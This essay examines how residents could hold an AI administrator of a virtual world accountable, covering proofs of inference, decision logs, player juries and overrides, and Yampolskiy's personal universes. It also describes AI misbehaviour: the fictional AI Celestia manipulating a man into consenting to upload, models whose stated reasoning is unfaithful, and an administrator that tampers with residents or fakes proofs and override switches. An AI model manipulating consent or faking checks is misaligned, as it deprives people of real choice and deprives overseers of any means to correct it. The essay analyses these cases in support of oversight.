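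| System | Model and size | Text covered | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 0.124 billion parameters | Not stated | 21.8 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | 16,384 tokens | 397.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | 223 seconds | Yes |

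zkGPT ran on an ordinary processor and the others on a single graphics chip, though not the same kind, so the times are not a fair race. FlashProve's model is also a mixture of experts, which uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for any one token.

By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one new token after the prompt. That could be enough for a one-word verdict but would be of little use for a story. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a different method of checking a model's work, reports that a FlashProve proof takes 58.8 seconds for a single prompt. The policy and the evidence would have to fit into 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. If the model reasons before its verdict, a proof of the last token also doesn't show whether the model wrote that reasoning. Sable covers a whole reply and any random choices in it.

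Nadia could check either kind of proof herself. FlashProve's proof is about 19 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is about seven times as large.

Sable's lack of secrecy matters in a virtual world even when the operator uses a public model and has no weights to hide. A proof covering several cases reveals the prompts to everyone who checks it, so if the prompts contained evidence, Nadia could learn what other residents had said or done.

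Both systems also prove the output of a modified model. Ordinary models use rounded decimals, and their results can vary slightly between runs, so both systems use versions that work only with whole numbers. In Solberg's test, the ordinary and whole-number versions of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token 86.3% of the time. An operator therefore has to judge players with the whole-number version from the start, since it cannot use that version to prove a decision the ordinary one made, and has to test the whole-number version's accuracy too. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system meant to avoid this modification by proving responses from a model as companies normally run it, including any hidden prompt.

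Solberg estimates that a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents on rented hardware. At that price, proving Activision's roughly 13,000 daily voice-chat penalties would cost about $830 a day, if a language model decided each case and each case were 4,096 tokens long. Proving a decision on each of Roblox's 6.1 billion daily chat messages would cost about $3.9 million a day even at a hundredth of that price. Commitments cost almost nothing by comparison, so an operator could commit to every decision and produce proofs only for penalties, or only when someone appeals.

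A faster proof can also check less of a model's computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds for zkLLM on a model of 7 billion parameters. The method reveals and checks only the values along a path through the network, so a single check could miss tampering elsewhere.

### The EU's public database

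No game operator is known to publish proofs like these. The largest working public decision log is a much simpler EU database, which anyone can search. Online platforms send it their statements of reasons under the Digital Services Act. The volume is very large, since Roblox alone took millions of measures in the EU in 2025.

*Record Sufficiency* (2026) examines the form platforms fill in. It has 35 fields, including the law or contract term behind the decision, an explanation of why the content falls under it, and a reference. The paper sets out ten questions about what a decision record must preserve, and every field helps to answer at least one of them. But the explanation is free text, so a platform can fill in the field without explaining anything, as Roblox did when it wrote only that a developer's tool violated its terms.

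Audits of the database found much the same pattern. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) found that platforms always filled in the required fields and so formally complied. Yet TikTok, Facebook, Snapchat and LinkedIn all filed some statements according to which they had moderated content before it was published. The database also contained duplicates, though the database itself probably caused them. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) summarizes an earlier study, which found that social media platforms left out many optional but informative details and that their entries often conflicted with their own transparency reports.

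*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) points out that the form also had no dedicated field to show that a measure, such as a ban, was against an account rather than a piece of content. Platforms had to choose "other" and explain in free text, which makes it hard to count bans, let alone wrongful ones.

Even so, the database let outsiders catch the impossible dates without seeing any of the content. But they cannot tell whether a decision was right, because the database must exclude personal data. An entry about Nadia could not include the chat and position records that would show whether she was obstructing Tom or protecting a friend. Commitments would help because the public entry could contain the code for the evidence, while only Nadia and an independent reviewer received the evidence itself.

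### Bad rules and unreliable reasons

Kroll and colleagues stress that a regular procedure does not make a rule good. If the town's policy suspended everyone who typed slowly, the log could still be complete and every proof valid. Residents could object to a published policy, but a commitment keeps the policy hidden. Zero-knowledge proofs can reduce this problem by testing a secret rule for a particular fault, although somebody has to think of each fault first. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a proof that a person's credit score would have been the same if their gender were reversed. An operator could similarly prove that a player's verdict would have been the same without an accessibility device, if the evidence identified the device separately.

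A proof can establish that the model gave "Nadia blocked the only exit for 94 seconds" as its reason in the log, but not that this is why it found a violation. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, which summarizes two papers from Anthropic, reports that models sometimes ignored their own written reasoning when they answered, and that larger models tended to do so more often. The models tested are now several generations old, so the finding is weak evidence of how often current models do this, but it shows that a sensible explanation can accompany a decision that had another cause.

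A reviewer can test a model's stated reason by changing the facts it relies on, which gives much better evidence than asking the model to explain itself again. If the model still finds a violation when 94 seconds in the record is changed to 5, the duration probably didn't determine the verdict. The reviewer could then change other facts, such as Nadia's name or her earlier rude remark to Tom, until the verdict changes. This works only if the log has preserved the exact evidence, model and settings. If the verdict varies by chance, the reviewer also needs to run each version several times.

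### Private conduct in the record

A log good enough to check a decision also records in detail what people said and did. Nadia's entry includes Tom's movements and chat, although nobody accused him of anything. In a harassment case, the evidence may contain things the victim never wanted a stranger to read. The requirement to log cases without a violation makes this privacy problem worse because it puts nearly everyone in the log.

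Operators can limit the exposure by letting residents see only their own entries, with other people's words removed where possible, and by giving a random sample to independent auditors who must keep it confidential. They can also delete evidence after a time. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a log, built from commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, that the public can audit while the records and rules stay secret. The log prevents back-dating and makes deletions accountable, so an operator could not quietly remove an embarrassing case.

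Once the evidence is deleted, though, nobody can rerun the case. The town could reasonably delete the evidence for Nadia's three-day suspension after her time to appeal had passed. A permanent ban is harder, because new evidence that the detection was faulty may appear years later. The operator would have to keep the player's records for as long as the ban lasted, or go on enforcing a decision it could no longer check.

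## Player juries, votes and overrides: letting residents reverse the machine

A resident who can prove from a log that the administrator was wrong usually depends on the operator to undo the decision. An override lets residents or their representatives suspend or reverse the administrator's decisions themselves. The best-known attempt in a game is Overwatch (unrelated to Blizzard's game of the same name), a player jury that Valve, the maker of Counter-Strike, introduced in 2013.

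### The jury and the model it trained

Valve invited players to serve as investigators based on their competitive wins, hours played, skill, account age and how rarely other players reported them. Each investigator watched eight rounds of a match, or about ten minutes, and Valve banned the accused if the investigators collectively agreed that an offense had occurred, according to its announcement as quoted by GameWatcher (2013). The replay called the accused "The Suspect" and hid the other players' names and all chat. For each of four charges, the investigator chose between insufficient evidence and "evident beyond a reasonable doubt", according to Rock Paper Shotgun. Valve also scored investigators for accuracy and sent more cases to those who scored well.

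Edgegap's *Anti Cheat Deep Dive*, an account of a 2018 talk by the Valve programmer John McDonald, says that a conviction needed about 99.8% confidence. Valve calculated this with a naive Bayes model, which starts from the odds that a suspect is cheating and multiplies them by a factor for each juror's vote $v_j$:

$$\frac{P(\text{cheat}\mid v)}{P(\text{honest}\mid v)}=\frac{P(\text{cheat})}{P(\text{honest})}\prod_j\frac{P(v_j\mid\text{cheat})}{P(v_j\mid\text{honest})}.$$

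Suppose a quarter of suspects cheat, and a juror convicts 80% of cheats and 4% of honest players. Each guilty vote then multiplies the odds of cheating by 20. Two guilty votes give 99.3% confidence, which is too low, and three give 99.96%. The model is naive because it treats the votes as independent, although all the jurors watch the same ten minutes.

By 2016 Valve had a large collection of recordings with verdicts from Overwatch, and McDonald used it to train a neural network called VACnet. For every shot, VACnet receives the changes in the player's aim from half a second before to a quarter of a second after, along with the weapon, the distance and the result. It uses 140 shots from eight rounds to estimate how likely a human juror is to convict.

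When the estimate was high, VACnet sent the case to Overwatch, where jurors decided it. Their verdicts were then used to retrain VACnet, which took about six hours. If cheat makers changed their products to fool VACnet, jurors could still recognize the cheating, and the next version would learn from their verdicts. McDonald was therefore willing to explain the system in public, while Embark keeps most of its methods secret.

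Volunteer jurors convicted in 15–30% of the cases that players reported and 80–95% of those from VACnet, McDonald told PC Gamer in *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters*. To reach 100 convictions, they therefore had to watch between 333 and 667 player-reported cases, but only 105 to 125 from VACnet. According to the abstract of McDonald's talk (2018), some types of cheat became a hundred times rarer.

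The 80–95% conviction rate measures how often VACnet correctly predicted jurors' verdicts, which is not quite the same as the share of suspects who were guilty. If jurors mistook some brilliant players for cheats, VACnet would learn to send them more brilliant players, and the conviction rate would stay high.

The opposite mistake, acquitting a cheater, was probably more common. FastML's *How to solve the cheaters problem in Counter Strike*, a critical blog post revised in 2020, argues that a strict standard of proof protects innocent players but lets subtle cheaters go. Someone who switches a cheat on for a few shots and then plays badly looks lucky, so the jury acquits and the model learns that such play is acceptable. Harvard's *Valve using machine learning and deep learning to catch cheaters on CS:GO* likewise reports that McDonald admitted VACnet was good only at catching blatant cheaters.

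FastML suggests letting jurors give their confidence as a percentage. A model can learn from "70% sure" as easily as from yes or no, and Valve could use the uncertain verdicts for matchmaking, where a mistake harms a player less than a ban does. This seems a good idea, though jurors would need feedback to learn what 70% sure feels like.

A British teenager known as 2Eggs connected a homemade model, HestiaNet, to his account and let it judge Overwatch cases in his place. According to Kotaku Australia, it submitted 14,782 reports, of which 14,515 (98%) succeeded. Some of its cases presumably came from VACnet, so HestiaNet may have been confirming VACnet's flags and supplying its training data. Even with accuracy this high, an operator that promises a human jury has to check that the jurors are human.

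### From verdicts to training labels

Valve replaced CS:GO with Counter-Strike 2 in September 2023 and left out Overwatch. Valve's successor to the original VACnet can cancel a match as soon as it detects a cheat, without waiting for a jury. In April 2024 Valve restored replay review, but only for "trusted partners", according to a one-line release note quoted in CSDB's *Is CS2 Anti-Cheat Better Than CS:GO's?*.

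Ordinary players returned as reviewers in August 2026, but with much less power. *Valve Returns Overwatch to CS2* (Понікарчик, 2026) reports that a small number of invited players now review suspicious moments, and that their verdicts train VACnet without directly affecting the suspect. PCGURU's *Még mindig nem CS:GO a CS2, de már az Overwatchot visszakaptuk* (2026) gives the new name as VACNet Labeling System and says reviewers answer four questions about short scenes the system has picked out, looking for aim assistance, seeing through walls, automated jumping and bot-like behavior.

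Short scenes make it harder for a cheater to avoid detection by playing badly elsewhere in the match, but they also remove context that might clear an honest player who made two lucky shots. Although a false label no longer bans anyone directly, it may train VACnet to repeat the mistake in thousands of matches.

A player whom VACnet wrongly flags now has no one to appeal to. According to Steam Support's *CS2* help pages, "irregular gameplay" leads to a cooldown, a temporary suspension of at least one day. The cooldown covers every game mode and extends to anyone in the player's party, and support staff cannot remove it. Valve's older software, VAC, looks for cheat programs. Its bans are permanent, and Steam Support accepts no appeals against them. Valve says its servers automatically undo any penalty it finds to be mistaken.

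Valve reversed a small number of erroneous VAC bans in December 2025 and again in January 2026, according to CSDB. PCGamesN's *Sizable VAC ban wave hits supposedly innocent CS2 players* (2026) reports that those who said they were innocent in January included a designer of a map Valve had just added to Counter-Strike 2. But players cannot start such a correction themselves, and Valve does not publish how many penalties it issues or reverses.

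### The League of Legends Tribunal

Riot Games ran a larger jury for its team game League of Legends from 2011. Jurors, who were players themselves, read the chat and statistics of players who had been repeatedly reported, and voted to punish or pardon them. In *STFU NOOB!*, Blackburn and Kwak (2014) trained a classifier on jury records covering 1.46 million accused players and more than 10 million reports.

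Riot said that its staff agreed with the Tribunal about 80% of the time. That rate is hard to judge without knowing the cases, because if staff would have punished 80% of the accused, a jury that convicted everyone would have agreed with them just as often. Riot closed the Tribunal in 2014 because it was too slow, and in 2015 began testing an automatic system that could send a penalty within about 15 minutes of a match. Valve later also sped up enforcement, by canceling matches live.

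### PolicyKit: procedures as programs

Valve and Riot could close their juries because they had designed them and owned the software. *PolicyKit* (Zhang, Hugh and Bernstein, 2020) lets a community write its own procedures as short programs, then runs them on services such as Slack and Reddit.

A policy states which actions it covers, whom to notify, how to decide whether an action passes, and what happens next. In a virtual town, a policy might cover every suspension by the AI administrator. The software would hold the suspension, message 12 random residents, and carry it out only if at least seven approved. Amending a policy is also an action, so another policy can require a two-thirds vote for amendments. Residents could then change how they overrule the AI without asking the operator to reprogram it.

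Zhang and colleagues built several procedures to demonstrate the system, including a random jury, a multistage caucus and an election modeled on Wikipedia's. These examples are good evidence that the software can express such procedures, but not that a large community would use them well.

Writing policies in code also gives power to whoever can program. *Pika* (Wang, Vincent and colleagues, 2024) replaces the code with forms. In its user studies, ten non-programmers wrote policies about 2.5 times as fast as seven programmers working in code. Both systems still need permission from the service they run on, and the service's owner can withdraw it.

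### Wikipedia's control of its bots

Wikipedia's editors have controlled automated administrators for longer than almost anyone. Someone who wants to run a bot on the English edition describes its task publicly, other editors comment, and a group of volunteers decides whether to approve it, usually after a limited trial. If an approved bot causes problems, any human administrator (an editor chosen by other editors) can block its account.

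ClueBot NG, which has removed vandalism since 2010, uses a neural network trained on edits that volunteers classified. Its operators report that it catches about 55% of vandalism if it may wrongly undo 0.25% of good edits, and about 40% at 0.1%, the setting they adopted. It normally avoids undoing the same person's edits to the same page twice in one day, so an innocent editor can often overrule it in seconds, without a jury, by putting the edit back.

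Switching the bot off also lets damage last longer. Wikipedia's ClueBot NG stopped working for four periods in early 2011, and *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used these as natural experiments. The typical time before someone undid a bad edit almost doubled, but people did eventually undo the edits the bot would have caught. Wikipedia could manage without its bot because damage to an article is easy to repair, but an evening of ruined matches in a shooter can't be undone.

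Editors have less power over the Wikimedia Foundation, which owns the servers. In 2014, after a vote, an administrator of the German Wikipedia disabled a new image viewer. The foundation restored it and created "superprotect", a level of protection that local administrators could not override. It withdrew superprotect the following year. In June 2025 the foundation paused a planned trial of AI-written article summaries soon after editors objected. The editors had no formal power to stop the trial, and the foundation probably paused it because it depends on their unpaid work. Paying players have similar influence over a world's operator only if many of them would leave together.

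### Principles chosen by a sample of the public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, let outsiders decide what a model should value. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), about 1,000 Americans, chosen to reflect the country's mix of age, gender, income and region, proposed 1,127 principles for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. Researchers removed irrelevant and duplicate proposals, turned the most widely supported ones into a "constitution", and trained a model to follow it.

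The voting software, Polis, sorts participants into groups that tend to vote alike. It then scores each statement by multiplying together the estimated shares of each group that agree with it, so a statement needs support in every group to score well, however large one group is. Suppose one group makes up 80% of participants. If 90% of that group and 20% of the smaller one support a statement, overall support is 76%, but the score is only $0.9\times0.2=0.18$. A statement that 70% of each group supports has lower overall support, at 70%, but scores 0.49.

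About half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public's version was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's and showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. The public also wanted AI to be accessible to people with disabilities, and Anthropic later added a principle based on this to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

In *Collective alignment*, OpenAI (2025) asked more than 1,000 people in many countries to judge its models' answers and compared their preferences with its own rules. It adopted some of the changes this suggested and declined others. Both companies took the public's views seriously, but neither had to follow them, and neither project let anyone reverse a particular decision.

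### Four designs for an override

A virtual world could give its residents four kinds of override, which differ in who can use them, how fast they work and whether the operator has to obey.

| Design | Who triggers it | Speed | Is the operator bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending the penalty during an appeal | The penalized resident | Immediate | Yes, if the software does it automatically |
| Randomly drawn jury | A resident who appeals | Hours or days | Only if the operator has promised to carry out verdicts |
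| Vote on the rule | A set number of residents, by petition | Weeks | Only by a prior promise, or by software it agrees not to alter |
| Emergency stop | A few elected representatives | Seconds or minutes | Yes, until it removes the switch |

Suspending a penalty while an appeal is pending helps innocent players most, because they lose nothing while they wait. It also helps guilty players, who would all appeal. In the earlier example of a detector that bans 9,000 cheats and 990 honest players, delaying the bans by a week would let all the cheats keep playing along with the honest players. That may be acceptable when the penalty is a mute or a blocked workshop door. For cheating, the operator could instead let people under appeal play only with one another, which would be miserable for the innocent but better than a ban. Valve's Trust Factor already matches players with similar trust scores,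 which McDonald said reduces the "blast radius" of cheating.

Juries suit disputes about what happened or whether a rule covers it, and votes suit disputes about the rule itself. The residents of Nadia's town might vote to exempt anyone protecting a wounded friend, but her suspension would stand unless they applied the exemption to past cases.

An emergency stop is best for sudden faults, such as the update that wrongly banned about 1,000 Apex Legends players. Cheaters would want to use it too, so several representatives should have to agree to it, and it should expire after a day unless residents renew it. It should stop only new penalties and leave detection running, so that the operator can deal with real cheaters afterwards.

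The operator's promise matters in every case. If its terms of service committed it to carrying out jury verdicts, residents would at least have something to enforce in court.

### Hostile majorities, organized voting and too many cases

Residents can be as unfair as any machine, and could vote to ban an unpopular dialect or the adapters that some disabled players need. In Collective Constitutional AI, a general sample of participants chose to protect disabled people, which is mildly reassuring. But they gave up nothing by agreeing with a principle, and players might vote differently if they thought adapters were helping their opponents win. Some protections should therefore be exempt from majority vote.

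Random juries don't solve this either. If 5% of residents belong to a minority, a jury of 12 has a 46% chance of including at least one of them. For the 0.5% who use unofficial devices in the earlier example, the chance is about 6%. A jury without one would need evidence from somebody who understands the device, and Overwatch didn't let the accused offer any.

Organized groups are a more immediate danger in games. Rubio reported in *CS:GO hackers cheat Overwatch system to circumvent bans* that cheaters claimed to have tools for swaying Overwatch verdicts. Groups can sway verdicts more easily when jurors volunteer. If a group contains 1% of the players but each member judges 50 times as many cases as anyone else, it casts about a third of the votes. If jurors were drawn at random and the number of cases per person were limited, the group would cast about 1% of the votes and could almost never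 control a jury.

Low turnout is a serious objection to votes on rules. In December 2012 Facebook let its users vote on changes that included ending such votes. About 669,000 took part, and 88% of them opposed the changes. The result would have bound Facebook only if 30% of its roughly one billion users had voted, so Facebook adopted the changes. A threshold that high lets an operator promise a binding vote with little risk of losing it. A random sample of 1,000 residents avoids the problem because it can represent a million reasonably well, provided that most of the people selected agree to take part.

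The number of cases is harder to deal with. Activision penalizes about 13,000 accounts a day over voice chat. If a tenth appealed to juries of 12 and each juror spent five minutes on a case, the juries would need 1,300 hours a day. At ten minutes a week each, that is about 55,000 volunteers, which a game of that size could probably find. Nobody could find enough jurors for all the messages Roblox filters, but juries could still judge a random sample of those decisions, including ones nobody appealed. If they rejected too many, the operator would have to retrain the filter or change its threshold.

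## One simulated universe per person: Yampolskiy's proposal and the objections to it

Residents of a shared world need votes and juries because they want different things from it. In *Personal Universes* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, proposes that a future superintelligent AI should instead give each person a separate simulated universe and keep adjusting it to that person's values. A resident could be a king, a villain or even a slave, and could undo anything they regretted.

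No such personal universe exists yet, since Genie 4's single-user worlds last about a minute. But only the administrator could hear a complaint in one, so the proposal is an extreme test of whether residents need accountability at all.

### The argument

Value alignment means getting an AI to pursue what people value. Yampolskiy divides the problem into learning each person's values, combining them in a way everyone can accept, and building a system that acts on the result. He assumes that someone will solve the first part, and he sets aside how to encode values in a computer. His proposal is meant to avoid having to combine people's values, which he thinks is probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests.

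Suppose an AI has to choose whether the world three people share will be quiet, festive or warlike. Ana ranks the options in that order. Ben prefers festive, then warlike, then quiet, and Chloe prefers warlike, then quiet, then festive. If the AI picks the quiet world, Ben and Chloe would both rather have the warlike one. If it picks the warlike world, Ana and Ben would rather have the festive one. If it picks the festive world, Ana and Chloe would rather have the quiet one. This is Condorcet's paradox, one of several results about voting that Yampolskiy cites. With three separate worlds, all three people get their first choice.

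His argument has five steps:

1. An AI can learn what each person values.
2. People's values conflict, so any single world will disappoint somebody.
3. Simulations can become indistinguishable from ordinary reality, and there will be enough computing power to give everyone one.
4. What happens in one person's universe doesn't affect anyone else.
5. Separate universes can therefore satisfy each person better than any compromise.

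The claim that the universes don't affect anyone else is the weakest, even if the technology works perfectly. Many people's values concern other people or the world outside the simulation. A father may want to live with his actual daughter, who wants to live elsewhere, and a copy of her wouldn't satisfy him. A conservationist wants the real rainforest to survive. Yampolskiy says his approach is strictly better for everyone except those who want other people's values to be satisfied less well, but neither the father nor the conservationist wants that.

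Yampolskiy would allow people to share a universe if they can agree on its values, with a "divorce" option if they fall out. He concedes that a shared universe would fit each of them less well. Sharing therefore brings back the need to compromise, though two people who choose to share can compromise far more easily than eight billion strangers.

Yampolskiy also thinks residents should probably forget that they are in a simulation, to protect them from solipsism syndrome, the feeling that nothing outside one's own mind is real. If the conservationist forgot, she might be happy, but only because she had a false belief about what she cared about most.

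### The other inhabitants

A personal universe may contain billions of other characters. Yampolskiy suggests that they could be philosophical zombies, which behave exactly like people but experience nothing. In that case the resident is alone, and the friends they make there feel nothing for them. If the characters do have experiences, they also have values, and the proposal implies that each of them should get a universe too, with an especially strong claim for those harmed by a resident who wanted to be a villain.

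In *How to Be a God*, Bartle (2022) asks what the creator of a world owes to characters like these. He points out that the creator decides whether they can suffer. Leaving suffering out is less work than putting it in, and a character can act hurt without suffering. He still expects creators to include suffering, mainly because players would find a world without it unconvincing.

Bartle thinks this needs a very good justification. Most modern societies hold that it is wrong to make someone suffer unless they agree or it prevents something worse. Characters cannot agree to be born into a world of suffering, because they would have to be asked before they existed. So only preventing something worse could justify their suffering, and granting a resident's wish for a more convincing massacre doesn't do that. An administrator that accepted this argument would have to refuse the wish or make sure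 the victims felt nothing.

### The work that remains

An administrator is still needed for several jobs, including deciding when to refuse and interpreting what residents say. Yampolskiy quotes a request for immortality from the Open-Source Wish Project, which tried to phrase common wishes so precisely that nothing could go wrong. The request lets the person die by saying "I wish to be dead" five times, without interruption and with conscious intent. An actor might say this while rehearsing a play, and so might someone with a depression that would lift in a month. Yampolskiy admits that such wording is far from foolproof and hopes that a well-aligned AI would make it unnecessary, but that AI would then have to decide what the actor meant.

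Even a clear wish can conflict with a later one. Suppose Ines asks for a polar expedition that she cannot call off, because she wants the danger to be real. On the ninth day she is freezing and begs to stop. If the administrator lets her stop, it spoils the adventure she asked for, and if it doesn't, it ignores a person in agony. Both wishes are hers, so an instruction to follow her values doesn't settle which one to obey.

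Yampolskiy wants each universe to adapt as its resident's values change, but the universe will also cause some of those changes. In 1980 Bartle wanted MUD's players to try being someone else, so he began playing a cheerful young woman named Polly. Players took this as permission, and men playing female characters became common in virtual worlds. He believes that players carried their new attitudes into ordinary life. If one character could have that effect, an administrator that controlled everyone a resident ever met could change the resident's values much more.

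It is hard to measure whether the AI administrator is doing well, because it can raise a resident's satisfaction either by improving the universe or by making the resident easier to please. Yampolskiy acknowledges that measures of satisfaction are easy to abuse, and assumes an AI that won't tamper with residents to improve its score. He also suggests asking residents for feedback while they watch a recording of themselves from outside their universe, or after they have tried other people's universes. Both are good ideas, but they work only if residents can really leave their own universe.

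The universes would also have to share computing resources. Yampolskiy describes a superintelligence that acts as an "operating system" for the physical world and divides resources between them. A resident who wants a galaxy full of conscious beings needs far more computing power than one who wants a cottage. Equal shares would be a sensible rule, and much easier to agree on than a complete morality. But it would still be one rule for everybody, and someone would have to choose it and enforce it against people who tried to sabotage their neighbors.

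One advantage, according to Yampolskiy, is that a failure of the AI would harm only the simulated universe and its inhabitants. That may be true of an AI that runs a single universe, but a failure of the AI underlying all the universes could harm everyone at once. He leaves the security of that underlying system to future work.

### Living beside abler minds

An administrator could do all this work well and still leave residents with little to do that matters. In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes this complaint about the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels. Its people live in health and luxury for about 400 years, while superintelligent Minds run the large ships and cities. His main objection, ahead of the Minds' meddling, is that they can do anything important better and faster, so people are no longer the main characters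 in their own story. He compares this to Narnia, where the lion Aslan could have defeated the White Witch without the four children.

He thinks giving people small roles to make them feel useful doesn't solve this. He would rather keep superintelligences off people's "playing field" while people gradually become more capable. Another option is to create people who don't mind being overshadowed.

A personal universe might not be the playing field he wants, because Ines's success as an explorer there would partly reflect how hard the administrator had made the journey. The administrator decides how thick the ice is, and Yampolskiy compares the challenges to levels in a well-designed video game, which suit the player's ability. Ines could still be the greatest explorer in her universe, and one commenter on *Amputation of Destiny* proposes almost exactly this, with superintelligences as game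 masters and inhabitants who sincerely admire the hero.

That needn't spoil her fun, since people still play chess even though computers easily beat them. Yudkowsky's objection matters more to people who want their actions to have lasting consequences for others, which a universe built around one person is unlikely to provide.

### Consent in *Friendship Is Optimal*

*Friendship Is Optimal* is a 2012 story by the pseudonymous writer Iceman. According to TV Tropes' plot summary, a programmer named Hanna builds an AI to run an online My Little Pony game. The AI appears as the pony Princess Celestia and has one drive, to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". It learns to upload people's minds into the game permanently, which destroys their bodies. Each person then lives in a "shard", a part of the game world designed around them.

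Hanna has given Celestia two safeguards. Celestia may not coerce anyone, and she needs a person's spoken or written consent before she uploads them or alters their mind. She obeys both, as Hanna defined them, and almost all of humanity ends up as ponies.

Lars, who cares mostly about money and status, despises the game. Celestia gives him a virtual beer at one of her centers, and a single glass makes him drunk, apparently because she has also put alcohol into his blood. He agrees to upload. After a miserable month as a pony, he learns that she could have changed his mind to make him enjoy it, but that he would have refused if she had offered this at the start. He asks why she didn't arrange things so that he would want the change. She stares at him, and he realizes that she did arrange them that way. She then alters his brain at his request.

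The first consent is easy to condemn, because Lars was drunk and any ordinary court would reject it. The second is also flawed, because Celestia had arranged the misery that made him want to give it. That flaw is much harder to see if one looks only at the moment he consented, when he understood and wanted what he was asking for. Consent protects people because they can refuse, and that protection is lost when the party asking can arrange the answer.

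Stricter wording would not help. In Jamie Wahls's *Utopia, LOL?*, a story published by Strange Horizons, an AI asks a man to consent to a simulation. It rejects "I suppose so" and "Yeah" and waits for a "Yes", but he barely knows what he is agreeing to. A better safeguard would let Lars talk to someone the administrator had not chosen and guarantee that his life would get no worse if he refused, but Celestia's rules required neither.

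Celestia also makes companions to order. David, a lonely student, falls in love with a game character named Butterscotch. When he uploads, Celestia gives Butterscotch a real mind and removes the constant bullying from her past. Butterscotch is happy, but she never had a chance to refuse the role.

### A kind master

Celestia is benevolent in her way, and most of her residents stay content for millions of years. The philosopher Philip Pettit would still say that they are not free. In *Republicanism* (1997), he considers a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave can do as he likes only while the master's mood lasts, so he has reason to flatter the master and watch his words. Pettit calls this domination, which means being subject to someone else's power to interfere, which one cannot control. Agreeing to it doesn't remove it, so Lars would be dominated even if he had been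 sober when he agreed to upload.

Bartle reaches a similar verdict about his own profession, the design of virtual worlds. He calls the gods of these worlds tyrants, even when they are popular, because the inhabitants never consented to the physics that governs them. In his view, designers cannot give up this power even if they want to. Players of the space game EVE Online elect a council, but Bartle says such players have a voice but not a say, because the designers kept a veto.

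Seth Lazar, another philosopher, applies this kind of question to AI in *Power and AI* (2022), where he argues that justifying power requires asking what it is used for, how it is exercised and whether the right party holds it. Good results answer only the first question. Lazar also counts shaping people's beliefs and desires as a form of power, which fits Celestia's treatment of Lars. In later work he argues that people need explanations of how others exercise power over them to judge whether that power is legitimate, but residents who had forgotten that they were in a simulation couldn't ask for such explanations.

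An obvious reply is that only the results for residents matter. Richard Arneson's *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004) defends a similar view about politics, that nobody has a right to a share of power unless sharing it produces the best outcome. Matthew Kramer, in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), imagines a giant who could easily rule a village but prefers to live alone in the hills. If he will certainly never come down, the villagers seem to have lost no freedom. Many readers of *Friendship Is Optimal* reason in a similar way. Gwern Branwen's *MLP* reports that readers split about evenly over whether the story describes a utopia, and that a typical reaction was to call it hell but still better than the world today.

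Nobody can know in advance that the administrator will be perfect. If that were certain, this reply would be strong, and Pettit's complaint might seem to be about status more than welfare. But suppose an excellent administrator runs a billion universes and seriously misreads one resident in a million each year, or 1,000 people. If outsiders find and correct every mistake within a year, no more than about 1,000 people are in trouble at any time. Without correction, the number grows to about a million after 1,000 years.

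The results are also hard to judge without an independent check. Lars is happy after Celestia alters his brain, so anyone judging by his happiness would count the whole episode as a success. One could instead measure what he wanted beforehand, but the administrator would do the measuring. People who care only about results therefore have good reason to want accountability too.

### Checking from the inside

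A resident would find it very hard to provide that check. Bartle told GamesBeat that the inhabitants of a virtual world have no more access to ours than we have to Mount Olympus, unless we give it to them. He was talking about computer characters, but the same would apply to a human resident who couldn't leave.

In the town of the earlier example, Nadia could check a cryptographic proof of the administrator's decision on her own computer. Ines's computer is part of the simulation, so the administrator can make it display "valid" whatever the proof contains. Ines could do some of the arithmetic in her head. The administrator cannot change the fact that 7 × 13 is 91, and she would notice a wrong answer unless it tampered with her mind. But correct arithmetic would show only that the numbers were consistent with one another, not that the log described what the machine outside had done.

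An override has the same weakness. If Ines pulls a lever that is supposed to suspend the administrator, the sky may flicker and a voice may announce that the administrator has stopped, but a fake lever could produce the same effects. Even leaving the simulation wouldn't prove that she is out, because she might wake up in a simulated laboratory.

Ines would be better off if she still had a body. Yampolskiy allows residents to be either software copies of people or living people whose bodies robots look after. Before a living Ines went in, she and her sister could secretly agree on two code words. Her sister would send "heron" if independent inspectors found that all was well and "kettle" if they did not. An administrator that couldn't read Ines's memory could block the message but would have little chance of forging it, and she could treat a long silence as a warning. They would need a new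 pair of words for each report. If Ines were software, her memories would be data on the administrator's machine, so the code would be useless. It would also be useless if she had forgotten, as Yampolskiy recommends, that there was an outside world.

The inspectors matter more than the code because they could examine the hardware, compare its records with what residents had asked for, and shut it down if necessary. Ines would benefit even if she could never confirm they existed, much as bank customers benefit from auditors they never meet. Bartle imagines that a character with a grievance could appeal to the world's designers and then to a court in the designers' own country, if there were a way to communicate with the court.

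All of this requires people outside the simulations. In *Friendship Is Optimal*, the last human on Earth refuses to upload and dies, leaving nobody who could switch off the AI, Celestia. If everyone had a personal universe, some people would have to take turns staying outside to watch the machine. They would share one world and have to agree on how to run it.
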